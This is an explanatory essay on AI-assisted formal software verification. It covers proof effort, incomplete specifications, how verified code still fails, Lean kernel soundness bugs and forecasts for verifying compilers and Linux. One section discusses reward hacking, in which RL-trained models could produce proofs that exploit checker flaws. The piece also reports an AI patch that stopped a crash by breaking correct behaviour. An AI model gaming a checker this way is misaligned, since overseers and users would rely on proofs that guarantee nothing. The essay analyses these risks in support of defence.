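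In another case from the same talk, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker enforces rules like Rust's about which parts of a program may change data. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repairs, while Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. One of them, for reasoning about function calls, took two days.

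Agents have also moved existing proofs from one proof assistant to another. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a port of CompCert to Lean that took six weeks with several agents working in parallel. CompCert's original proof took years, but a port can follow the argument that Leroy's group already found.

This ability is recent. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found it surprisingly good at such proofs, though it still needed a human "project manager". In July 2025, agents were still so weak at Rocq that the blockchain company Category Labs spent four person-weeks writing a proof about transaction fees by hand. A year later, in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company guessed that agents could do more than 95% of that work, leaving less than a week for humans.

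Benchmarks show similar progress on small problems. On CLEVER, a set of programming tasks, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, accepted 81.3%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the same task can have more than one reasonable specification.

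### Effort per line

The table sets the main cases beside seL4. A dash means that there is no published figure to give.

| Project | What the proof covers | Property | Lines of proof | Time | Bugs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | Functional correctness | 200,000 | 20 person-years | 144 in the C code |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | No crashes, up to a set input size | – | – | Hundreds |
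| SymCrypt | SHA-3 and ML-KEM in Rust | Functional correctness | – | – | – |
| Signal | An Arm program linked with libsignal | Secrecy and authentication | 6.5 million | 4 weeks | No new ones |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | Only permitted console output | 1.6 million | 102 days | 11 |
| lf-lean | 6,000 lines of Rocq | Equivalent translation | 215,000 | 15 hours of human work | – |
| Move borrow checker | The checker's rules | Correctness of the rules | 39,000 | 27 working days | – |

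xv6 is the closest match to seL4. If the two people who verified it worked on nothing else for 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years, or 0.08 person-years per thousand lines of code. seL4 took 2.3 person-years per thousand lines, about 27 times as much. Not all of the difference is due to AI, because MachCSL builds on Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs that did not exist when the seL4 project began in 2005. The comparison also excludes the agents' computing costs, and the two proofs establish different properties.

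The speedup from AI varies widely between projects. Sergey's estimate for Move implies that AI made the work four or five times faster, while Theorem's figure for lf-lean is 350 times. In lf-lean, a program generated every specification and the agents needed human help with only six statements, whereas the Move proof needed new ideas from an expert.

The proofs have become much longer. xv6 took about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, 1.6 million lines would have taken 160 person-years to write by hand, though people would probably have written a shorter proof. Length matters less when nobody has to write or read the proof, but a longer proof still takes more computer time, because the checker has to recheck the affected parts whenever the code changes.

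## Where do the specifications come from?

A university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the protocol of the Signal messenger in half a day, for less than $500. Inc. Russia reports that a similar job had earlier taken three specialists five months. When proofs cost so little, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. A proof assistant rejects a wrong proof, but no comparable check rejects a wrong specification. If someone forgets a condition when writing the specification, the proof usually gets easier and the proof assistant still accepts it.

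Kleppmann predicted this shift in 2025, and verification companies now report it from their own work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof covers only a particular model of the code and a particular specification. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026), AI systems proved theorems about cryptographic code, but people still had to design the specifications.

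### True and worthless

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that it return a list in order, the function can meet it by returning the empty list every time. "In order" means that for every two positions i < j, the number at i is no larger than the number at j, and the empty list meets this condition because it has no positions to compare.

The missing condition has to tie the output to the input, and some natural attempts at it fail. Suppose the input is [3, 1, 3]:

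| Condition added to "in order" | Wrong output that still passes |
| --- | --- |
| The output has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| The same values appear in both | [1, 3] |
| Same length and same values | [1, 1, 3] |
| Every value appears equally often in both | None |

With the last condition, the specification allows only one answer, since the smallest number has to come first, then the next smallest, and so on. If the list holds records, such as people to be sorted by age, two people of the same age may still come out in either order. This is harmless unless another program relies on ties keeping their original order, in which case the specification needs another condition.

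Incomplete specifications appear in real documents. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues explain a kind of testing in which a programmer states a general rule and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. Their example test for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass. They also give two ordinary tests with exact answers, such as [1, 2, 3] for [1, 3, 2], and either would catch the fault. Trying a specification on a few inputs with known answers is an easy way to find out that it accepts too much.

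Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher at MIT, proposes a more demanding test for specifications in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*. He imagines a government that hires two bitter rivals as contractors for each software project. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, the second contractor would deliver a program that always returns the empty list.

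Chlipala also gives a requirement for a vending machine: while product X is in stock, when a customer presses the button for X and inserts the price, the machine shall dispense one X. He objects that the English phrases are ambiguous, but the requirement would be incomplete even if every phrase were precise, because it doesn't forbid the machine to dispense X to people who haven't paid.

A partial specification can still be useful. Klaus and colleagues worked on a function that decides how much a cryptographic protocol shrinks its data in each round. An AI system proved that the function's result never exceeds a set maximum and never shrinks the data below the intended final size. The protocol is unsound if either bound fails. But a function that always returned 0 would satisfy both bounds, so the proofs rule out dangerous results without determining the correct one.

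### Five sources

Published standards give the strongest specifications, and the best standards are in cryptography. Microsoft's team could follow the ML-KEM standard line by line. Klaus and colleagues took one of their definitions from ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic protocols, and proved that the Rust code computes the same thing. A program that always returned 0 could not meet that specification.

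However, proving that code meets a standard doesn't rule out faults in the standard itself. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that a Claude research model discovered a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems related to ML-KEM. At the sizes used in practice, the algorithm is far slower than known attacks, so it doesn't break the cipher. If someone did find a practical attack, Microsoft's theorem would still be true, but the code would be a correct implementation of a broken cipher.

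People also have to check the translation from prose into a formal language. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply, exists as a paper, a set of Lean statements and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that the team won't promise that all three agree, and that someone has to review the Lean statements by hand. Most software has no standard precise enough to translate.

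Generic properties such as memory safety avoid this problem because the same specification applies to every program, whatever its purpose. For the same reason, they miss every fault that depends on what a program is for. NOVA, a system built by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 557 of them (4%) were memory or calculation errors, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Many of the others were access control failures, where the software checks who a user is but not whether that user may do what they asked.

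Unit 42 has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the count. The 4% also depends on which languages the projects use. PHP, Java and Python already prevent most memory errors, and the findings in those languages were mostly about access control. In C and C++ the findings clustered in memory safety, which is still the obvious first property to prove there.

"Never crashes" has a further weakness as a specification when an agent is allowed to change the code. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes how researchers at Northwestern University tested AI agents on 112 real security bugs. With Claude Opus 4.7, a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the tests that the project's maintainers had written for their own fix. One patch for a PHP bug raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash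 but also broke some calls that PHP is supposed to handle. An agent that repairs a program in order to prove that it never crashes could do the same, and the proof would still succeed.

Specifications can come from existing tests, which can be turned into theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest example, in which proofs about 123 libraries started from fuzz harnesses. But a theorem made from a test covers only what someone thought to check. A function without a harness gets no theorem, and a harness that checks only for crashes produces a theorem only about crashes.

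An older program can serve as the specification for a new one, which must then produce the same output on every input. Nobody has to understand the old program to write such a specification. Theorem used this approach in lf-lean, its translation of a textbook. The startup Asari AI used a weaker form, with tests in place of proofs, when its agents rewrote four C libraries in Rust, one of them from spacecraft flight software. According to *The Other Half of the AI Boom*, an admiring profile in IBTimes UK, the agents ran both versions on the same tests and compared every value.

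When an old program is the specification, its bugs count as correct behaviour. Asari AI's agents found and fixed bugs that people had missed for years, and in those places the C program could no longer be the authority. An old program is also too strict, because it specifies details that nobody cares about. Chlipala uses database queries to make the general point in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*. Unless a query specifies an order, the database may return the rows in any order, so it can choose the fastest method. If an old database were the specification, its successor would have to reproduce even the accidental order of its rows.

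Finally, an AI system can draft the specification. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that read the names, documentation and comments in more than 100 popular Python packages, inferred rules the code should obey, and tested whether it did. For example, it inferred that samples from the Wald distribution must be positive. The numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative ones, and its maintainers accepted a fix. The researchers checked 50 of the agent's 984 bug reports and judged 56% to be real bugs. A model then ranked all the reports, and 86% of the top-scoring ones were real.

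A drafted rule can be plausible and still wrong. The agent reported that easter(), a function in a Python date library, returned a date that wasn't a Sunday for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended and came from a difference between calendar systems. Only they could say that the rule "Easter falls on a Sunday" didn't apply. A failing test at least leads someone to ask them, but when an inferred rule is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, have warned that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

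One remedy is to test a drafted rule before spending effort on a proof. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, in which an agent writes down the assumptions behind its judgement that a piece of code is safe, such as that two parts of a program agree on the number of channels. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that violate these assumptions. A violation means that either the code has a bug or the agent misunderstood the code. On two benchmarks, this method found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other agent systems.

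### How much the rule is worth

A logic bug is a violation of a rule the software is supposed to obey, often one that nobody wrote down. The program keeps running but gives a wrong result, so tools that watch for crashes miss it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measured how much easier it is to find such a bug when the rule is known.

The researchers collected 21 such bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and asked it for inputs that would trigger the bug. A bug counted as found if an input produced different results in the old and repaired versions. Each method had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run. In half of the experiment the model had only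 the code, and in the other half the researchers also told it the rule the code had to obey.

They compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests its suspicions. In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code is right, and no machine checks the argument. The other two methods combined the model with a fuzzer or with symbolic execution, in which a tool runs the program on unknowns instead of particular values and uses a solver to find inputs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results:

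| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found from the code and the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

So for a model that reads code well, the missing rule was most of the difficulty. This fits the experience of the verification companies, but it is only indirect evidence about formal specifications, because the study used neither formal specifications nor machine-checked proofs. A model could be good at finding bugs, which takes one bad input, but poor at proving there are none, which takes an argument about every input.

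The informed trials were also easier than writing a specification in advance, because the researchers already knew each bug and could give the model exactly the rule that the code broke. Someone who specifies SQLite from scratch has to write hundreds of rules without knowing which one the code violates. The score of 21 out of 21 therefore shows what a model can do when somebody has already picked out the right rule. The study doesn't measure how often people or models would pick it.

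Models may also have seen some of the bugs in training. When the team asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed through 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed later. Memory would help most when a model has only the code, so the rule may matter even more for unfamiliar bugs than the table suggests.

Models are getting better at working out rules for themselves. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The improvement also holds for the nine bugs that no model recalled. Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, though it still missed four.

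The team then used the informal proofs to look for unknown bugs, with especially good results on two programs with a clear purpose. They found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. Each has a short, public central rule. The verifier must not accept an unsafe program, and the compiler must not accept safe Rust code that reads freed memory.

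### Old software and lost intentions

Most of the software that people depend on has neither a standard nor a short rule that covers everything it does. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay about how philanthropists could pay for verification, calls it foolish to have agents write verified replacements for popular open-source programs wholesale. Much of what these programs are meant to do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and social-media posts that the agent never sees. The people who run a program may not know every purpose it serves, and they certainly don't know everything it does.

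Chlipala replied in the comments that this problem won't matter much in the long term, because most specifications describe components inside a larger system. If someone proves a theorem about the whole system, mistakes in the inner specifications come to light by themselves. The sorting function shows how:

1. A program sorts a list and then uses binary search to answer whether a given number is in it.
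2. The outer specification requires the answer "yes" exactly when the number is in the original list.
3. Suppose the inner specification of the sorting function requires only an ordered output. The proof of the whole program then gets stuck, because nothing guarantees that the sorted list still contains the original numbers.
4. Whoever is writing the proof has to add the missing condition to the inner specification.
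5. If they add a condition that is too strong, the proof of the sorting function fails instead.

Once the whole proof is complete, nobody has to read the inner specification, and it is no longer part of the trusted base. The xv6 proof worked this way on a larger scale, starting from a theorem about the console.

The method catches only mistakes that matter to the outer theorem. If the outer specification of the lookup program were just "never crashes", the empty-list sorting function would pass. The argument therefore depends on finding a good outer specification, and for some purposes one is easy to state. Another commenter on the essay gave the example of a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs: "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it". Proving this requires a model of the machine, but the specification doesn't have to describe how Linux behaves.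 Category Labs had a similarly short property for its blockchain: any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. As of June 2026, a violation would have stopped the processing of a whole block of transactions.

A sandbox that refused to run anything would also satisfy the commenter's sentence, as the commenter acknowledged by calling it useless in isolation. The commenter therefore proposed making a small set of changes to Linux, then proving both the sandbox property and that the changed system agrees with the original on almost all inputs. The commenter's sentence would then cover security, and the old code would stand in for the intentions that nobody wrote down. The difficulty would be in defining "almost", because someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

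Chlipala gives the example of a nuclear power plant that needs new control software after the engineers who understood the old requirements have retired. He expects AI systems to redesign the whole plant, with a simpler specification tied to the goal of producing electricity safely, rather than reconstruct the old requirements. He may eventually be right, but that doesn't help an operator who has to replace one component next year. The plant's outer specification would also be long, because it has to describe the reactor. Chlipala says the largest remaining risk may lie in how a specification describes the systems around the program.

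Users of ordinary software come to depend on behaviour the developers never promised, an observation known as Hyrum's law. If agents regenerate a program from its specification, any of this behaviour can change. Chlipala mainly answers that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help remove them. He adds that when the users are programs, a developer could check each new version against their code before releasing it. For human users, he considers the question open. The essay's objection is hardest to answer when people rely on undocumented behaviour, which a model reading the code cannot always distinguish from a bug.

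## How can a program that has been proved correct still fail?

Even if the specification is perfect, a proof covers only what the theorem states. Software with a valid proof has failed because of unproved code around it, real inputs that violated the proof's preconditions, hardware that behaved differently from the model, and faults in the tool that checked the proof.

### The code around the proof

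*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a blogger's attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip. This AI-written Lean version of zlib comes with a proof that decompression undoes compression for any data under one gigabyte. Before giving the code to Claude, the blogger deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction and compression. It also used tools that detect invalid memory access, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

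In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside it. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger either one.

The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If a ZIP file gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more into them, which is a buffer overflow. This is the same mistake as in Bentley's binary search, but in code that every Lean proof about a running program relies on. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

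The second fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorems covered. The reader requested as much memory as the file specified, and crashed when that was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

The clean result for the verified code is due partly to the language, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. But it is consistent with an earlier finding. According to kirancodes.me, researchers who tested compilers with a tool called Csmith in 2011 found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

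Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found much the same in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), a study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The team then built a toolkit for testing these parts that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, so ordinary testing is still worthwhile after a proof, especially for the parts the proof doesn't cover.

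### Theorems narrower than the announcement

In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced that it and the company Nethermind had verified the entire core of SP1 Hypercube. This system runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, so others can trust the result without rerunning the program. It imitates a RISC-V processor. Each executed instruction becomes a row of numbers, which is valid only if it satisfies certain equations. According to Succinct, Lean proofs showed that valid rows match the official RISC-V specification for 62 kinds of instruction.

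SP1 later failed a standard RISC-V test for one of the 62, as Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains. The instruction, JALR, jumps to an address that it computes from a stored number and an offset:

1. Suppose the stored number is 1,000 and the offset is 1. The sum is 1,001.
2. RISC-V requires the processor to set the last binary digit to zero, so the program should jump to 1,000.
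3. SP1 left out this step and kept 1,001.
4. SP1 also required the address to be a multiple of 4. Since 1,001 is not, it crashed without producing a proof.

The theorem about JALR was still true, because its precondition that the sum is already a multiple of 4 excludes every input that triggers the bug. The verification also aimed to prove only that every run SP1 accepts is correct (soundness), not that SP1 accepts every correct run (completeness). An attacker could perhaps have used the bug to stall a service, but not to pass off a false result. Compilers rarely produce addresses that trigger the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release.

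Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V specification. Only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. Three had no theorem. Six had theorems that relied on unfinished steps, and four of those also had the wrong specification. JALR's theorem had its overly narrow precondition. Because of a copying error, the last theorem had two preconditions that required the same number to be both 0 and 1. No input can satisfy both, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but Lean's checker still accepted it. SP1 did handle that instruction correctly.

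Even the 51 complete theorems cover only one instruction each. Combining them into a theorem about a whole run requires further facts that nobody had proved, for example about how SP1's memory behaves. The announcement listed this gap among its assumptions, but a reader who saw only the words "entire core" would not have known about it.

A dispute over cryptographic libraries involved the same ambiguity. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three libraries from CE Labs, including one called libcrux. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Only one side's account is quoted here, but both claims can be true if the bugs lie in the unverified parts of the libraries, which customers install along with the verified parts.

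### Leaks through the hardware

A proof about a program relies on a mathematical model of the processor, and real processors do things that the models leave out. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit the predictions processors make to save time. A processor predicts the outcome of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory.

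Suppose a program reads entry x of a list only if x is smaller than the list's length, and then uses the value it read to choose an entry in a second table. An attacker who can supply x can proceed like this:

1. The attacker supplies valid values of x many times, until the processor expects the check to succeed.
2. The attacker supplies an x beyond the end of the list, at a position where a secret is stored.
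3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads the secret, and fetches the matching entry of the second table into the cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the secret.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each entry of the second table. The fast one reveals the secret.

A proof that a program is memory-safe can be valid because, in the usual model, the program never reads a list after a check on the index fails. But a real processor may guess that the check will pass and read the list before the check finishes. Proofs that a program's memory accesses don't depend on secrets have the same gap unless their model includes this guessing.

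The seL4 team acknowledges in its list of assumptions that the kernel's confidentiality proof leaves out timing, so the proof does not rule out Spectre attacks. This omission does not affect the proofs of functional correctness and integrity, because Spectre reads data without changing it.

A proof that a program is correct can depend on assumptions about the hardware. One is that no device writes to memory without going through the processor, as disks and network cards often do for speed. A system that uses such devices needs either trustworthy driver software or extra hardware that restricts where each device can write. Another assumption is that memory keeps what the program stored there. An attack called Rowhammer breaks that assumption on some chips by reading one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

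### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

The developers' postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the fault to how the kernel checks definitions of new data types. To check a tree defined as a node with a list of smaller trees, for example, the kernel generates a helper definition in which a specialised type replaces "list of trees". Some types have a parameter that their contents never mention, and those parameters disappeared from the helper definition. The kernel therefore never checked the expressions supplied for them, and a malformed expression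 there was enough to prove a contradiction. Lean normally catches the malformed expression before it reaches the kernel, but Kumar's proof used Lean's own programming features to send the definition to the kernel directly.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. Lean's logic was sound, but the program that implements it was missing a check.

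The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel ignored, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract a field from a record, and the malformed expression was of that kind. Nanoda's fix had come out a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

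Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, warned in its release notice *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) that the bug worked even against Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists several more kernel bugs, including a second one that affected Comparator. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes three further ways to prove a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Two relied on kernel bugs. The third relied on another overflow, in the 32-bit counter that Lean's runtime uses to track how many references to an object exist. Forcing the counter to wrap round corrupted the kernel's memory.

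Nobody reported such a bug in the kernel during the life of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4's kernel is more complicated, partly because it handles nested types like the tree directly. But AI models had also become good at finding these bugs by 2026, so the cluster of bugs that summer is weak evidence that Lean had become less reliable.

Other verification tools have had similar faults. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains how a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, an automatic solver and alternative to Z3, could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

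Lean users can also enlarge the trusted base themselves. The native_decide command settles a question by running compiled code, which is faster than using the kernel but requires trust in the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a function that extracts part of a text. Given an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, while its compiled version returned the entire text. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the command that prints a theorem's axioms revealed the extra assumption.

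### Authors who profit from a flaw

When people wrote proofs by hand, a flaw like the Collatz one was mostly harmless, because nobody trying to prove a true theorem would write such a strange definition by accident. Lean FRO says the three September bugs likewise need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source.

At companies that use AI agents to write proofs, the agents now write most of them. Developers train some models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If success means that Lean accepts the proof, a proof that exploits a flaw in Lean gets the same reward as a valid one. A single exploit that proves a contradiction could be used to "verify" any program, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

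People used to provide a second check by reading proofs, but they cannot do this for long AI-written ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, takes about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to digest.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is signed by Max and Thomas, who have bet $256 on the danger. Max expects that within a year an AI-written false proof will pass Comparator and that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to expose it. Thomas also expects AI systems to cheat, but thinks people will notice sooner, because exploits need unusual commands and Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source text produces an error.

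The Collatz case supports Thomas, since reviewers could easily spot the cheat in the proof. However, suspicious experts examine a disproof of a famous conjecture but not a proof that an image decoder never crashes, so a false proof about the decoder could survive much longer.

### How far the remedies go

Checking a proof with several independent kernels is the simplest defence. In a talk, Lean FRO (2026) pointed out that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The table compares nanoda with lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, on the bugs of summer 2026, which show how independent the two kernels are. A dash means that Lean's developers give no result.

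| Flaw in Lean's official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz bug) | Lacked this flaw, but an old version accepted the proof because of another | Had the same flaw |
| Answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | Caught both known exploits | – |
| Failure to reject an expression of unclear type | Accepted the false proof | Believed to be unaffected |
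| Overflow of the reference counter | Unaffected | – |

Lean4lean had the Collatz flaw because its author had adapted that part from the official kernel. A second kernel is therefore useful only in the parts its authors did not copy from the first. Kumar's proof also shows that one file can exploit different bugs in two kernels at once. Fooling two kernels still takes more work than fooling one, if users keep both up to date. In its plans for September 2026 to February 2027, Lean FRO promises a single command that rechecks a project with every kernel shipped with Lean.

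A stronger remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. Mario Carneiro and others are doing this for lean4lean, but their proof does not yet cover nested types, where the Collatz bug was. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a checker that has been proved correct. Candle uses a simpler logic, so a Lean proof would need translating before Candle could check it.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean can show that a kernel follows Lean's rules, but proving that those rules never lead to a contradiction requires trusting a stronger system.

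A proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example that looks like a proof of 1 + 0 = 0. An earlier line redefines "+" as multiplication, so the theorem actually states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. Lean's standard checks at the time accepted it, and printing the theorem still showed 1 + 0 = 0.

Comparator addresses this. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as data that cannot run code. It then compares the proved statement with the intended one in their internal form, where "+" has become a reference to a particular function. It also has the kernel check the proof. According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package site, it can also run nanoda, but only if the user switches that on. Some tasks leave a definition for the proof's author to fill in, and a person still has to read that definition.

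Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler and the language runtime, as in the work on xv6 and on a program linked with Signal's library. A complete proof of this kind for lean-zip would have had to cover the runtime's memory allocation, and it would have failed at the sum n + 24. However, these proofs are much longer, and they require people to trust a formal description of the processor instead of the compiler. That description can also be wrong, as the xv6 work showed. A proof about machine code also doesn't rule out Spectre attacks unless the description covers speculative execution.

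## Could widely used operating systems, compilers and chips be verified within a few years?

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving forecast how far verification would get by the end of 2027. Irving gave a probability of more than 80% to each of three results:

- proofs that clang and gcc, two of the most widely used C and C++ compilers, are correct
- a proof that Linux has no memory errors
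- a correctness proof of an entire chip inside a major hardware company

If each had exactly an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of getting all three would be 51%. But better proof-writing agents would help with all of them, so the joint chance is probably higher.

Irving added the caveats that AI systems will write part of the specifications, and that resistance to denial of service (attacks that stop a system or make it extremely slow) would need a redesigned system. A program that fills the memory until nothing else can run commits no memory error, so Linux could satisfy Irving's forecast and still be easy to disable this way.

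### Compilers

A theorem like CompCert's for clang or gcc would clearly count as success, but it would need an exact definition of what C programs mean. For example, a C compiler may replace the test x + 1 > x with "true" when x is a signed integer, because the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined. On a machine where integers wrap around, the test is false when x is the largest integer, so the replacement is correct only if the theorem doesn't cover runs that overflow. But Linux is compiled with an option that makes signed integers wrap around, and there the same replacement would be a bug. A specification of gcc has to settle thousands of such points, including the meaning of gcc's own extensions to C, so Irving's caveat about AI-written specifications matters a lot here.

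Translation validation is an easier approach that checks the compiler's work without proving the compiler itself correct. After each step, a tool tries to prove that the program still behaves the same on every input, and reports a failure if it cannot. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) applies language models to this task for LLVM, the toolkit on which clang is built. Validation protects only the programs that somebody has checked, so it falls short of Irving's forecast, but it may be enough for a company that wants to trust one particular program.

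Agents can already port, improve and write verified compilers. In *CompCert4Lean*, one expert and a team of agents ported CompCert to Lean. GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours of active work on optimisation, after which the compiled programs ran 11.7% faster on 29 small tests and the correctness theorem still held. With the same budget, the original Rocq version improved by only 2.3%. Claude Code also wrote all the code and proofs in Lean for Axon, a new compiler (Rinard, 2026).

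These compilers are much smaller than clang and gcc and were designed to be verified. By December 2026 no proof of clang or gcc had appeared. A commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests that such a proof may matter less than it seems, because a verified compiler only saves people from repeating work in proofs about machine code, such as the one for xv6.

### Linux

A proof that Linux has no memory errors would have to hold whatever the programs running on the kernel do. The source code has over 40 million lines, but much of it supports hardware that any given machine lacks. A proof for one version that people actually run, on one type of processor, would reasonably satisfy the forecast.

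Memory safety is also harder to define for a kernel than for an ordinary program, because the kernel assigns memory to programs. A memory-safety theorem needs a model of the processor's address translation and of every device that writes to memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to build their own device models for xv6. They ran 77 tests comparing their whole machine model with an emulator, a real chip and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies, some of them harmless.

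xv6 is about a six-thousandth the size of Linux. Work on Linux itself has begun with small pieces. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, funded by the think tank RAND, to verify about 1,200 lines of the kernel's code for WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections. The target is both memory safety and correct behaviour, and two teams are working in parallel, one in Rocq and one in Lean.

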